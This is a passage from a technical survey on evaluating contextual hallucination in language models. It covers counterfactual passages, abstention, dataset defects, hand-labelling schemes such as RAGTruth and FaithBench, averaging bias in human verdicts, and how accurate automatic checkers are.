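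The effect of position also depends on the model and the length of the context. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the answer was near the end. In long contexts, they often used an answer in the middle more easily than one at the start, unlike in the 2023 results. Researchers who publish a rate therefore need to report the number of distractors, how they chose them and where they placed the gold passage. The *Lookback Lens* experiments, for instance, supplied three documents with each question, so their rates do not show how a model performs with twenty.

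### Passages that contradict what the model remembers

GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer over half of these questions without a passage, so testing whether a model uses the passage requires altered passages, like the one about chromosomes that Simhi and colleagues used. Longpre and colleagues wrote a program to make them. It selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaces every mention of that answer in the gold passage with another answer of the same type, usually drawn from elsewhere in the dataset.

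They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, so that a failure on the altered version would not reflect a question that was simply too hard. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of responses that give the original answer and *p*<sub>s</sub> the share that give the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

*M*<sub>R</sub> = *p*<sub>o</sub> / (*p*<sub>o</sub> + *p*<sub>s</sub>).

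A model that always follows the passage has a ratio of 0. Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, on Natural Questions and found that it seldom gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and larger versions had higher ratios.

Many of the remaining answers matched neither version, and the ratio excludes them. A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 0.29. For a study of contextual hallucination, that 30% matters as much as the remembered answers, so the published results should include all three shares.

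Automatic editing also spoils some passages. In samples the researchers checked by hand, 84% of the altered passages were fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. They identified the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals. The editing may therefore account for a few percentage points of any error rate on altered passages.

Neeman and colleagues used the same method to make altered versions of 1,365 test questions. A T5 model with ordinary training answered 79.3% correctly with the original passages and 66.8% with the altered ones. Training on altered passages, and on empty or irrelevant passages where the right response was "unanswerable", raised accuracy on the altered versions to 85.0%. The ordinary model's drop was therefore largely due to its training, since the same design could learn to follow the passage.

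Later models, which are prompted rather than trained for the task, may follow a passage more readily. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) examined cases where a genuine passage contradicted the model's remembered answer. On Natural Questions, a prompted Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters kept its remembered answer only 1.4% of the time. In another 19.0% of cases, it dropped that answer but gave a different wrong one. When the researchers inserted the remembered answer into the passage after the words "Unrelated text:", the model kept it 12.5% of the time. Real search results often mention several plausible names, so the 12.5% figure may be closer to ordinary use.

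A model may understand an altered passage and still answer from memory, which is another weakness of using such passages to test reading. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, suggest using invented subjects, which the model cannot remember anything about. They took 50 simple questions and made three versions of each passage. For example, one version said truthfully that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights, another said that she fought for immigrants' rights, and the third said that "the Zogloxians" fought for women's rights. GPT-3.5 did almost perfectly on the true and invented versions but scored below 70 out of 100, on a measure of word overlap, when the passage contradicted its memory. Since it could evidently read the sentences, the conflict with its memory was the source of its difficulty.

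Models did misread passages about invented subjects when the passage described something hypothetical. A passage saying that the Zogloxians could have fought for women's rights does not establish what they fought for, so a model should decline to answer that question, but the models often answered anyway. With real subjects, even models that had followed plainly false statements, such as GPT-4, relied on their own knowledge when the statement was hypothetical. A test made only of simple factual sentences may therefore overstate how well a model keeps to its context.

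Small changes to the prompt also change the result. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models follow altered passages more closely when the prompt asks for an opinion found in the passage instead of a fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) finds that the phrasing of the question, and even unrelated prose, can substantially change how far a model relies on memory. The additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant also affects this reliance, increasing it in some model families and reducing it in others. A memorisation ratio therefore describes how a model behaves with a particular prompt.

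### Passages that may lack the answer

In ordinary use, nobody has marked the gold passage in advance. A search program returns the passages that look most relevant, and the answer may not be in any of them. This setup is closest to a working product, but it mixes search failures with reading failures. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of search results from 20 to 50, accuracy rose by only about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3.

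Joren and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure by labelling each question's passages as sufficient or insufficient before looking at the response. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", a passage that says only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The label does not depend on the known answer, so a passage can be sufficient but wrong, like the one about Taiwan.

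To check whether a model could do this labelling, people labelled 115 deliberately difficult examples from four question sets, including Natural Questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with them 93.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% for a search of the passages for the known answer. Such a search can match an irrelevant passage. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the answer to "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?" is "seven", which also appears in a passage about the seven states that tax food at the full rate.

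People judged the context insufficient for 52 of the same 115 examples. The table shows what five models did on those 52, and its last column is the sum of the correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Answered at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 26.9% |
| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 44.2% |
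| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 50.0% |

Joren and colleagues count only wrong answers as hallucinations, and by that measure GPT-4o does best. The strict definition of contextual hallucination also includes correct answers that the context doesn't support, so the last column is the better measure, and there Gemini 1.5 Flash ranks first. Neither ranking is reliable with only 52 questions. But because the ranking depends on the definition, a researcher has to decide whether a lucky guess or a remembered fact counts as a success before saying which model hallucinates less.

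Models abstained more often than they gave wrong answers on this small set. On the study's larger sets, which Gemini labelled, they tended to do the opposite, especially when a question required several facts. Models also seemed to abstain less when they were given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without passages to 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%.

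An instruction to abstain can make a model abstain even when the passages contain the answer. Adlakha and colleagues told four models to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 did so for 98.4% of irrelevant passages, but also for 47.4% of gold passages. Alpaca, a small model, never abstained with either kind of passage. A test with only irrelevant passages would rate GPT-3.5 as nearly perfect, so tests of abstention also need a matching set of answerable questions.

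Newer models still make both kinds of error. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested models on Japanese and English tasks and found that many filled gaps in the evidence with plausible but unsupported statements. When sources contradicted each other, Claude Sonnet 4 detected the conflict and abstained every time, while many other models relied on a single source. Claude was also the most prone to abstain when the evidence was sufficient. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large open model, wrongly abstained on 12% of answerable tasks.

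*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages and instructed it to answer only from the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs. It could have answered many of the questions from memory, since it got 83.7% right with no passages, about six points more than with ordinary search results. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. The runs without passages necessarily used a different instruction, so their results are not strictly comparable with those from the runs with passages. The consistent abstention is close to ideal for a test of grounding, although it would look like a failure in a test of accuracy.

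Researchers disagree on which of these to reward. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, hold that a model which knows the answer should still give it when the passage is irrelevant. Neeman et al. and Adlakha et al. want it to decline. The first rule makes sense for a general assistant whose user just wants the right answer. The second is better for grounded generation, because the user cannot trace a remembered answer to the text.

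Studies also disagree about altered passages. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on passages in which a plausible wrong answer has replaced the right one. Longpre and colleagues made similar substitutions but counted the substitute as the right response, whereas the 2026 study counts abstention as right. The other four passages in its test contain no answer, so the model can suspect the false answer only by comparing it with what it remembers or by noticing that the edit reads oddly. A model perfectly faithful to the passages would give the false answer and fail. The test is therefore useful for studying resistance to misinformation, but failing it is not contextual hallucination.

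### Defects in the questions and answers

Some apparent errors come from the dataset. Adlakha and colleagues found that the questions in Natural Questions often require a list, but the dataset records each item as a separate answer. For a question about the states of the north-eastern United States, "Vermont" and "Maine" would be separate answers, and a response naming both would match neither exactly. Joren and colleagues show a similar problem with dates: "August 13, 1896" fails to match "13 August 1896". They used a language model to compare meanings instead of exact wording, which raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 60.1% to 83.4% on one set of questions with sufficient context.

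Other answers in the dataset are out of date. For the question of which American football team Robert Griffin III plays for, the dataset's answer is that he is "currently a free agent". Liu and colleagues took their passages from a late-2018 copy of Wikipedia, according to which he plays for the Baltimore Ravens. A model that answers correctly from this passage is therefore marked wrong. Comparing the response with the passage instead of the dataset's answer avoids this problem.

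Ambiguous questions are harder to fix. The answer to "Who won NFL football coach of the year?" depends on the season, and a distractor about another season may contain a reasonable answer. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on questions that other researchers had marked as unambiguous and found similar effects of position, so ambiguity does not explain their main result. Ambiguity could still inflate a hallucination rate if the people or programs labelling answers count only the gold passage as support.

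Even the gold passage is sometimes irrelevant to its question. In the faithfulness study by Adlakha and colleagues, annotators first checked each passage for relevance, and the researchers discarded 56 of 600 responses because their passages were irrelevant. Keeping those responses might have made a model look overcautious for declining to answer or correct for answering from memory.

Models can answer many of the questions without the passage, and this is the defect most likely to grow. Shaier and colleagues recommend asking each question closed-book first and reporting results separately for questions the model can and cannot answer. If the model could not answer a question closed-book, a correct answer with the passage is better evidence that it used the passage. However, the split has to be redone for every model. As models memorise more, they will fail fewer questions closed-book, and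 a growing share of those may have ambiguous wording or faulty answers. Altered passages and invented subjects avoid that difficulty, but they test the model on text that no one would normally give it.

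## Deciding what counts as a hallucination and labelling by hand

After a model has written its summaries or answers, annotators compare them with the context and mark the errors. They can do this consistently only if the evaluator has first decided whether a true statement missing from the context is an error, how far a reader may infer beyond the context's words, and whether one error makes the whole response count as hallucinated. Benchmarks differ on all three. In one benchmark, a model's hallucination rate is 48% or 83% depending only on how the evaluator treats true and disputed additions.

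### True statements that the context does not support

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2022) gives an example from XSum. The article reports a speech on asylum seekers by a "Mr Juncker". The BART system's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Both the office and the first name are correct, but neither is in the article, perhaps because they were in the opening sentence that XSum removes. Cao and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and argue that it helps the reader, who might not otherwise know who Mr Juncker is.

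To find out how common such additions are, they used a program to extract 2,838 named entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, from 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. Two of the researchers and three graduate students checked these against the articles and, where necessary, the web. The article supported 67.7% of the entities, and another 1.9% misrepresented something in it. The rest were unsupported additions, about half of them true (15.5% of all entities) and the others either false or impossible to confirm (14.8%).

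That seems to contradict Maynez and colleagues, who found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations on the same dataset were erroneous. BART is a stronger system than those they tested, but the two studies also judged different units. Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately, while Maynez and colleagues' annotators judged whole summaries, so one false detail made a summary false even if its other additions were true.

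Maynez and colleagues, who tolerate true additions, would accept the Juncker title. Niu and colleagues are stricter in RAGTruth. Their annotators mark any detail missing from the context, such as a police officer's name or a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, even if it may be true. Models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date, and products that supply documents usually instruct the model not to add unsupported facts. The annotators also label additions that may be true "implicit true", so that other researchers can exclude them.

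RAGTruth marks 29% of the hallucinated spans in its answers to questions as true additions to the source, compared with 8% in its news summaries. Not counting these additions as hallucinations would therefore remove a much larger share of the errors from question answering than from summarisation.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) grades hallucinations instead of choosing between these positions. An "unwanted" span contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither inferable from it nor true. A "benign" span is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept it. People would disagree about whether a "questionable" span is a hallucination.

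Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that these grades are too subjective for annotators to apply consistently. Their benchmark, VeriGray, labels a sentence "Out-Dependent" if it follows from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators who use this label must cite a web page that supplies that knowledge. In one example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary follows only if the reader knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket.

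These schemes would treat the Juncker title as follows:

| Scheme | Label for the title | Does it count as a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic | Yes, but an acceptable one |
| Cao and colleagues | Factual hallucination | Yes, but separately from false ones |
| RAGTruth | Baseless information, "implicit true" | Yes, unless the user removes marked spans |
| FaithBench | Benign | Only in the broadest of three published rates |
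| VeriGray | Out-Dependent | Neither faithful nor unfaithful |

On average, about 9% of the sentences that models wrote for VeriGray fell into the middle category, Out-Dependent, while even leading models such as GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6% of sentences. Whether true additions count as hallucinations can therefore affect the hallucination rate as much as the clear errors do.

### How much a reader may infer

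Maynez and colleagues don't count inferences from the document as hallucinations, but readers differ in what they can infer. Ding and colleagues try to define the boundary with logic. In their definitions, *D* is the document, *E* is outside knowledge, *s* is a sentence of the summary, and ⊨ means "logically implies".

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in *s* | A close paraphrase |
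| Implicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but *D* lacks such an equivalent | "Not the first time" that a city received a championship without bidding, when the article mentions an earlier case |
| Out-Dependent | *D* does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do | The green jacket |
| Fabricated | *D* does not contradict *s*, and *D* and *E* together do not imply it | A golfer's two holes-in-one "tying the record", when the record was for the whole day's play |
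| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ not-*s* | A boxing-style "eighth defence" credited to the challenger instead of the champion |

Two further labels cover sentences with no factual content and sentences whose verdict depends on how they are read. The scheme treats knowledge of the language as part of the document, so an annotator doesn't need outside evidence that "shut" means "closed".

Some cases are still unclear. The Humber Bridge passage gives a speed of 62 miles an hour, and "about 100 kilometres an hour" follows from it only if the reader knows how long a mile is. One annotator might treat that as part of the word's meaning and another as outside knowledge. RAGTruth's published examples include a similar case, in which a recipe says to stir onions into mashed potatoes and a model wrote "cooked onions". This is labelled a hallucination, although many cooks would also assume the onions were cooked.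 Evaluators can settle such cases only by giving annotators worked examples.

### Labelling a response, a sentence, a claim or a span

Under the strict rule, one unsupported statement makes a response a hallucination. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this rule to RAGTruth's answers, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contains a marked span of any type. A misspelt name then counts the same as an invented medical instruction. Labelling smaller units better distinguishes a slightly wrong response from a mostly wrong one.

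Suppose a model summarises the bridge passage like this:

> High winds closed the Humber Bridge, which opened in 1981, to lorries on Tuesday. Cars kept crossing at up to 50 miles an hour. One driver waited nine hours at Hessle.

This response contains about seven atomic claims, which are statements too small to divide further, such as "the bridge opened in 1981". The opening date is true but absent from the passage, and the passage gives the speed limit as 30.

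| Unit | Number in the response | Hallucinated, strict rule | Hallucinated, if true additions pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| Sentence | 3 | 2 (67%) | 1 (33%) |
| Atomic claim | 7 | 2 (29%) | 1 (14%) |
| Span | 31 words | 2 spans (6.5 per hundred words) | 1 span (3.2 per hundred words) |

Labelling the whole response is quickest but doesn't show where the error is. A program can easily split the response into sentences, but a long sentence can mix a false detail with true ones. Labelling atomic claims avoids this, but somebody has to divide the text into claims, and two people might find six or eight in this response instead of seven.

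Spans locate errors most precisely, but annotators have to agree on where each span starts and ends. One might mark only "50" and another the whole phrase about speed. Cao and colleagues note that the annotators of the 2020 XSum study often marked an entire summary when it misrepresented the article, so their spans can include accurate names. Omissions are also hard to mark. If the summary had dropped "to lorries", the missing words would have caused the error, so an annotator would have to mark "closed" instead.

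Converting labels from a larger unit to a smaller one makes them look more precise than they are. *CORTEX* (2026) derived token labels from HalluRAG, a dataset that labels only sentences, by marking every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. In the bridge summary, this would mark 24 of the 31 words, whereas an annotator marking only "which opened in 1981" and "50" would mark five. Converting in the other direction is safer, because a sentence or response that contains a marked span contains an error.

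### How annotators labelled RAGTruth

RAGTruth is one of the most widely used sets of hand labels, and Niu and colleagues built it in these steps:

1. They collected 2,965 inputs: 943 news articles, 989 everyday questions from a set called MS MARCO, each with three passages, and 1,033 records of restaurants and nightlife businesses.
2. Six models wrote one response to each input, giving 17,790 responses. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The prompt for questions told them to rely strictly on the passages and to say so if the answer was missing.
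3. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field saw the context on one page with all six responses. They marked each hallucinated span and gave it one of four types.
4. Two annotators labelled every response independently. If their labels differed considerably, a third review followed.
5. Annotators added marks for disputed cases, including "implicit true".

The four types separate contradictions from additions, and obvious errors from subtle ones:

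| Type | Context | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of 500 injured people travelled to hospital by road | A team "airlifted" them |
| Subtle conflict | A law covers "disparaging" trademarks | It covers "disqualified" ones |
| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced and she later met the surviving band members at a premiere | The couple "later reconciled" |
| Subtle baseless information | A bar has an "amazing happy hour" | The happy hour runs daily from 4 to 7 p.m. |

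The last example shows that "subtle" is a loose label, since the invented hours could easily send a customer to the bar at the wrong time. The types describe how hard an error is to notice more than how much harm it does.

Another of the extra marks covers blank fields in the business records. If a record leaves the outdoor seating field empty and a model writes that there is no outdoor seating, RAGTruth counts an error but marks the blank field as the cause. Such spans make up 59% of GPT-4's hallucinated spans on the business records and 18% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The two models have similar totals when these spans are included, 354 for GPT-4 and 384 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but excluding them leaves GPT-4 with 145 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 315.

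The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. About 43% of all the responses contain a hallucination, so two people who labelled at random at that rate would agree on 51% of responses by chance. Agreeing on spans is harder because annotators can agree that a response contains a hallucination and still mark different words.

Two annotators can also agree and both miss the same error. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's labels with a revised set. The labels differ in 1,546 cases, and the original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of them. In one context, an illness affected 100 people, of whom 95 were passengers and five were crew. The response gives "100 passengers and 5 crew", an error that is easy to miss because both numbers appear in the context.

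Not all of these changes correct a mistake. Of the 3,540 added spans, 39% are unsupported generalisations and 18% are inferences stated as fact, and a more lenient annotator might have noticed many of these and chosen not to label them. The 25% that involve numbers or logic are stronger evidence that annotators missed errors.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured annotators' accuracy directly, using 18 people trained to label sentences against long contexts. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore first collected two votes per sentence, then added more, up to six, when annotators disagreed. Long contexts probably made this task harder than RAGTruth's, but a single annotator's label is evidently weak evidence about any one response.

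### How FaithBench chose its summaries

Bao and colleagues wanted annotators to focus on difficult cases. They took the summaries by ten models from eight families from those used for Vectara's public leaderboard. They then ran five automatic detectors on each summary, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, and called a summary "challenging" if the detectors gave conflicting results.

FaithBench kept the ten summaries of each passage together, so that every model faced the same material. It selected the 115 passages with the largest number of challenging summaries, at least seven of the ten for each passage. After a pilot study, it removed passages that contradicted themselves or required specialist knowledge of European sports. The final set has 750 summaries of 75 passages. Two or three of the 11 annotators read each summary, and the summary took the worst grade that any of them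 gave to any of its spans. From best to worst, the grades were consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1st) | 53.3% (1st) | 66.7% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2nd) | 53.3% (1st) | 61.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3rd) | 61.3% (4th) | 82.7% (7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6th) | 64.0% (5th) | 69.3% (4th) |
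| Command-R | 68.0% (8th) | 84.0% (10th) | 92.0% (10th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from joint third to seventh when benign additions count as hallucinations, because the worst fault in 21% of its summaries was a benign addition. It would rank above Gemini 1.5 Flash only if the evaluator values added background knowledge rather than forbidding it. Small differences between models mean little, since each model has only 75 summaries. For example, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo in the first column is three summaries.

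None of these percentages estimates how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. The selection favours passages on which detectors disagree and leaves out most of the summaries that all detectors would pass. Suppose detectors agree on 900 of 1,000 summaries, of which 20 are hallucinated, and disagree on the other 100, of which 50 are hallucinated. The overall rate is 7%, but annotators who read only the disputed summaries find 50%. People also wrote some of the passages to trick models, for example by combining facts about two people in the same profession. Bao and colleagues warn that their results, including the rankings, may not hold for all samples. VeriGray takes its documents from FaithBench, so the same caution applies to its rates.

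The difficult material also affected agreement. Bao and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After a round of discussion, alpha was 0.75 for separating consistent summaries from unwanted ones and 0.58 when questionable ones formed a separate class. Before the discussion, when annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, even though most of them were specialists in detecting hallucinations. Cao and colleagues, whose annotators judged one entity at a time, reported 0.81 on Fleiss's kappa, a similar scale. Their narrower question and unfiltered sample probably both made agreement easier.

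### Whether annotators apply the strict rule

Many benchmarks collect one verdict on a whole summary, on the assumption that annotators will reject it for a single error. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this assumption in *Averaging Bias*. They suspected that people accept a summary when most of its sentences are right, because checking every sentence is tiring and an overall impression is easier to form.

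The test starts by labelling each sentence 1 if it is faithful and 0 if it is not. The minimum rule gives a summary the lowest of these labels, so one unfaithful sentence makes the score 0. The mean rule averages them, so a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence scores 0.67. If people judge a whole summary unfaithful because of one unfaithful sentence, their verdicts should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

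The difference can be small even in ideal conditions. Suppose that the sentence labels are perfect, that people apply the strict rule perfectly, and that each of a summary's *M* sentences is faithful with probability *p*. The correlation with the minimum is then 1, and the correlation with the mean is

√[ *Mp*<sup>*M*−1</sup> / (1 + *p* + … + *p*<sup>*M*−1</sup>) ].

If *p* is 0.9, this comes to 0.95 for three sentences and 0.82 for eight.

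The benchmarks had no sentence labels, so five open models supplied them as judges. The human verdicts came from four collections. AggreFact-CNN has 1,017 summaries from CNN/DailyMail, and AggreFact-Other has 644 items, mostly claims and answers rather than summaries. DiverSumm has 563 longer summaries of material such as government reports and scientific papers. HaluEval has 20,000 news summaries, half of them deliberately corrupted. Each cell gives the correlation of the human verdict with the minimum, then with the mean:

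| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

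The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. Most of the gaps on the latter two are well within the margin of error. Zhang, Feng and Zhou used a simulation to show that a small gap does not rule out bias in the labels. On AggreFact-CNN, the mean would lead by only 0.03 even if 60% of the verdicts followed an averaging rule.

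Errors by the judges could also explain the result. One false alarm drops the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only slightly, so an unreliable judge could make the mean look better even if people were strict. The researchers calculated that the test can tolerate errors on 17.5% of sentences in AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% in AggreFact-Other, and any rate below 50% in the other two benchmarks. They then labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that every judge's error rate was below the limit. However, all five confidence intervals for AggreFact-CNN in their table extend past 17.5%, to between 22% and 26%, although they write that the intervals are below the limit too. The judges may therefore have been too unreliable for the test on that benchmark.

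### What the manual audit found

The audit gives more direct evidence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou called a summary suspicious if its human label was "faithful" but all five judges had rejected at least one sentence. They then reread the sentences that all five had rejected in up to 25 suspicious summaries from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Suspicious share of summaries labelled faithful | Rejected sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
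|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

People had approved some summaries that contained real errors. In one, a football team had won consecutive games against Arsenal and West Brom, but the article supported only the second win. On AggreFact-CNN, the collection most like an ordinary test of news summaries, only 15 summaries were suspicious. That is a lower bound, because an error counted only if all five judges caught it.

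The same pattern appeared within sentences. In two other datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, people had labelled sentences, and a model divided each sentence into about five smaller claims. For every judge on both datasets, the mean of the claim scores correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had passed and 9.8% of those in MSumBench. The researchers reread ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. In one, the summary reported "unanimous support" for a resolution when the source said only that "the ayes have it". The other eleven were false alarms, which weaken the minimum more than the mean, so the correlations are less persuasive than the confirmed errors.

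### Longer responses and the limits of the study

The strict rule and an averaging rule give the same verdict on a one-sentence response, but they diverge as responses get longer. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being faithful, the strict rule rejects 14% of summaries with three sentences, 34% with eight and 54% with fifteen. An averaging rule that accepts any summary with at least half of its sentences faithful would reject fewer than 1% at each length. Averaging therefore cannot affect the verdict on a one-sentence XSum summary or a short answer to a Natural Questions item, but it could hide many errors in a long report. This could make a model that writes long responses look better than it is, and distort comparisons between tasks with different response lengths.

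This follows from arithmetic, and the study does not show that the bias itself grows with length. DiverSumm has the longest summaries, averaging 8.5 sentences, but the evidence of averaging there was among the weakest.

The two benchmarks with the clearest results also have the least suitable labels. HaluEval assumed that CNN/DailyMail reference summaries were faithful, though no annotator had confirmed this, and some contain leftover web text. In AggreFact-Other, automatic sentence splitting often produced fragments, and the researchers could label only 28 of 61 sampled sentences. For two judges on that benchmark, accepting an item if any one sentence was faithful matched the human labels better than taking the mean across sentences, which is hard to explain as an effect of averaging.

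Annotators first labelled several other subsets by span or sentence, and later researchers converted those labels to a single verdict by rejecting any summary with an error. The annotators never gave an overall impression, so if a summary with an error passed, they had overlooked the error or tolerated it in that span or sentence. Random oversights would also make verdicts resemble the mean, because a summary with one error is more likely to pass than one with four. The test can show that labels depart from the strict rule, but it cannot distinguish averaging from oversight.

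The researchers did all the rereading themselves, and in the audit they labelled only the sentences that the judges had rejected, which may have inclined them to agree with the judges. The confirmed errors are still a good reason to collect a label for each sentence and let a program apply the strict rule, instead of asking annotators for one overall verdict. The results from TofuEval and MSumBench suggest that this would reduce the problem but not remove it, because people also pass individual sentences that are only mostly right.

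## Labelling by machine, and whether it carries over from one task to the other

Labelling by hand is slow, so many published hallucination rates come from a program that checks each response against its context. Chuang and colleagues paid only about $12 for GPT-4o to label 1,000 CNN/DailyMail summaries and about $16 for 2,655 answers to Natural Questions. But comparing summarisation with question answering is fair only if the program is equally accurate on both, and most programs tested so far are not.

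### Four kinds of automatic checker

An entailment model, such as the classifier that Maynez and colleagues tried on XSum, is trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether the second follows from the first. Given the passage about the Humber Bridge and the sentence "Cars kept crossing at up to 50 miles an hour", it should return a low score. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) describes two such models. AlignScore splits the response into sentences and the source into chunks, scores each sentence against every chunk, and combines the scores. MiniCheck was trained partly on documents with sentences removed, so that the remaining text no longer supported claims based on the full document. Both models score whole sentences and cannot show which words are wrong.

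A judge is a general language model given written instructions to decide whether the context supports a response. It needs no special training, and it can give reasons or list the unsupported phrases. But its accuracy varies between datasets. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared many judges with human labels. GPT-4o scored 62.3 on CNN/DailyMail summaries, 74.9 on XSum summaries and 81.8 on RAGTruth. OpenAI's o3 scored 67.8, 77.2 and 80.6. Errors in the human labels may explain part of this variation.

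A span detector marks individual words as hallucinated. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trained one on RAGTruth's hand labels. The detector takes the context, question and answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens and gives each answer token a probability of being hallucinated. It then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a span. In the sentence about the bridge, it should ideally mark only "50". The larger of its two versions has 396 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model, and the system checks 30 to 60 responses a second on one graphics processor.

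An internal detector is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise hallucinations from the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Some detectors use attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. Others use hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a token at each layer. These detectors usually require access to the internals of the model that wrote the response, which companies seldom give for their commercial models.

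### Errors that differ between tasks

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the checker flags. Kovács and Recski report both for RAGTruth's test set, treating the hand labels as correct, and compare LettuceDetect with earlier results for GPT-4-turbo as a judge. The last column is recall divided by precision, which gives the number of responses flagged for each one that annotators labelled as hallucinated.

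| Checker | Task | Precision | Recall | Flags per hallucinated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Questions | 33.2% | 90.6% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Summaries | 31.5% | 97.6% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Business records | 64.3% | 100% | 1.6 |
| LettuceDetect, large | Questions | 65.9% | 75.0% | 1.1 |
| LettuceDetect, large | Summaries | 64.0% | 55.9% | 0.9 |
| LettuceDetect, large | Business records | 90.5% | 86.7% | 1.0 |

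GPT-4-turbo flagged nearly every hallucinated summary, but the annotators had marked no error in about two-thirds of the summaries it flagged. A hallucination rate based on its labels would be about three times the annotators' rate. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed, since later reviewers found many missed errors in RAGTruth, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

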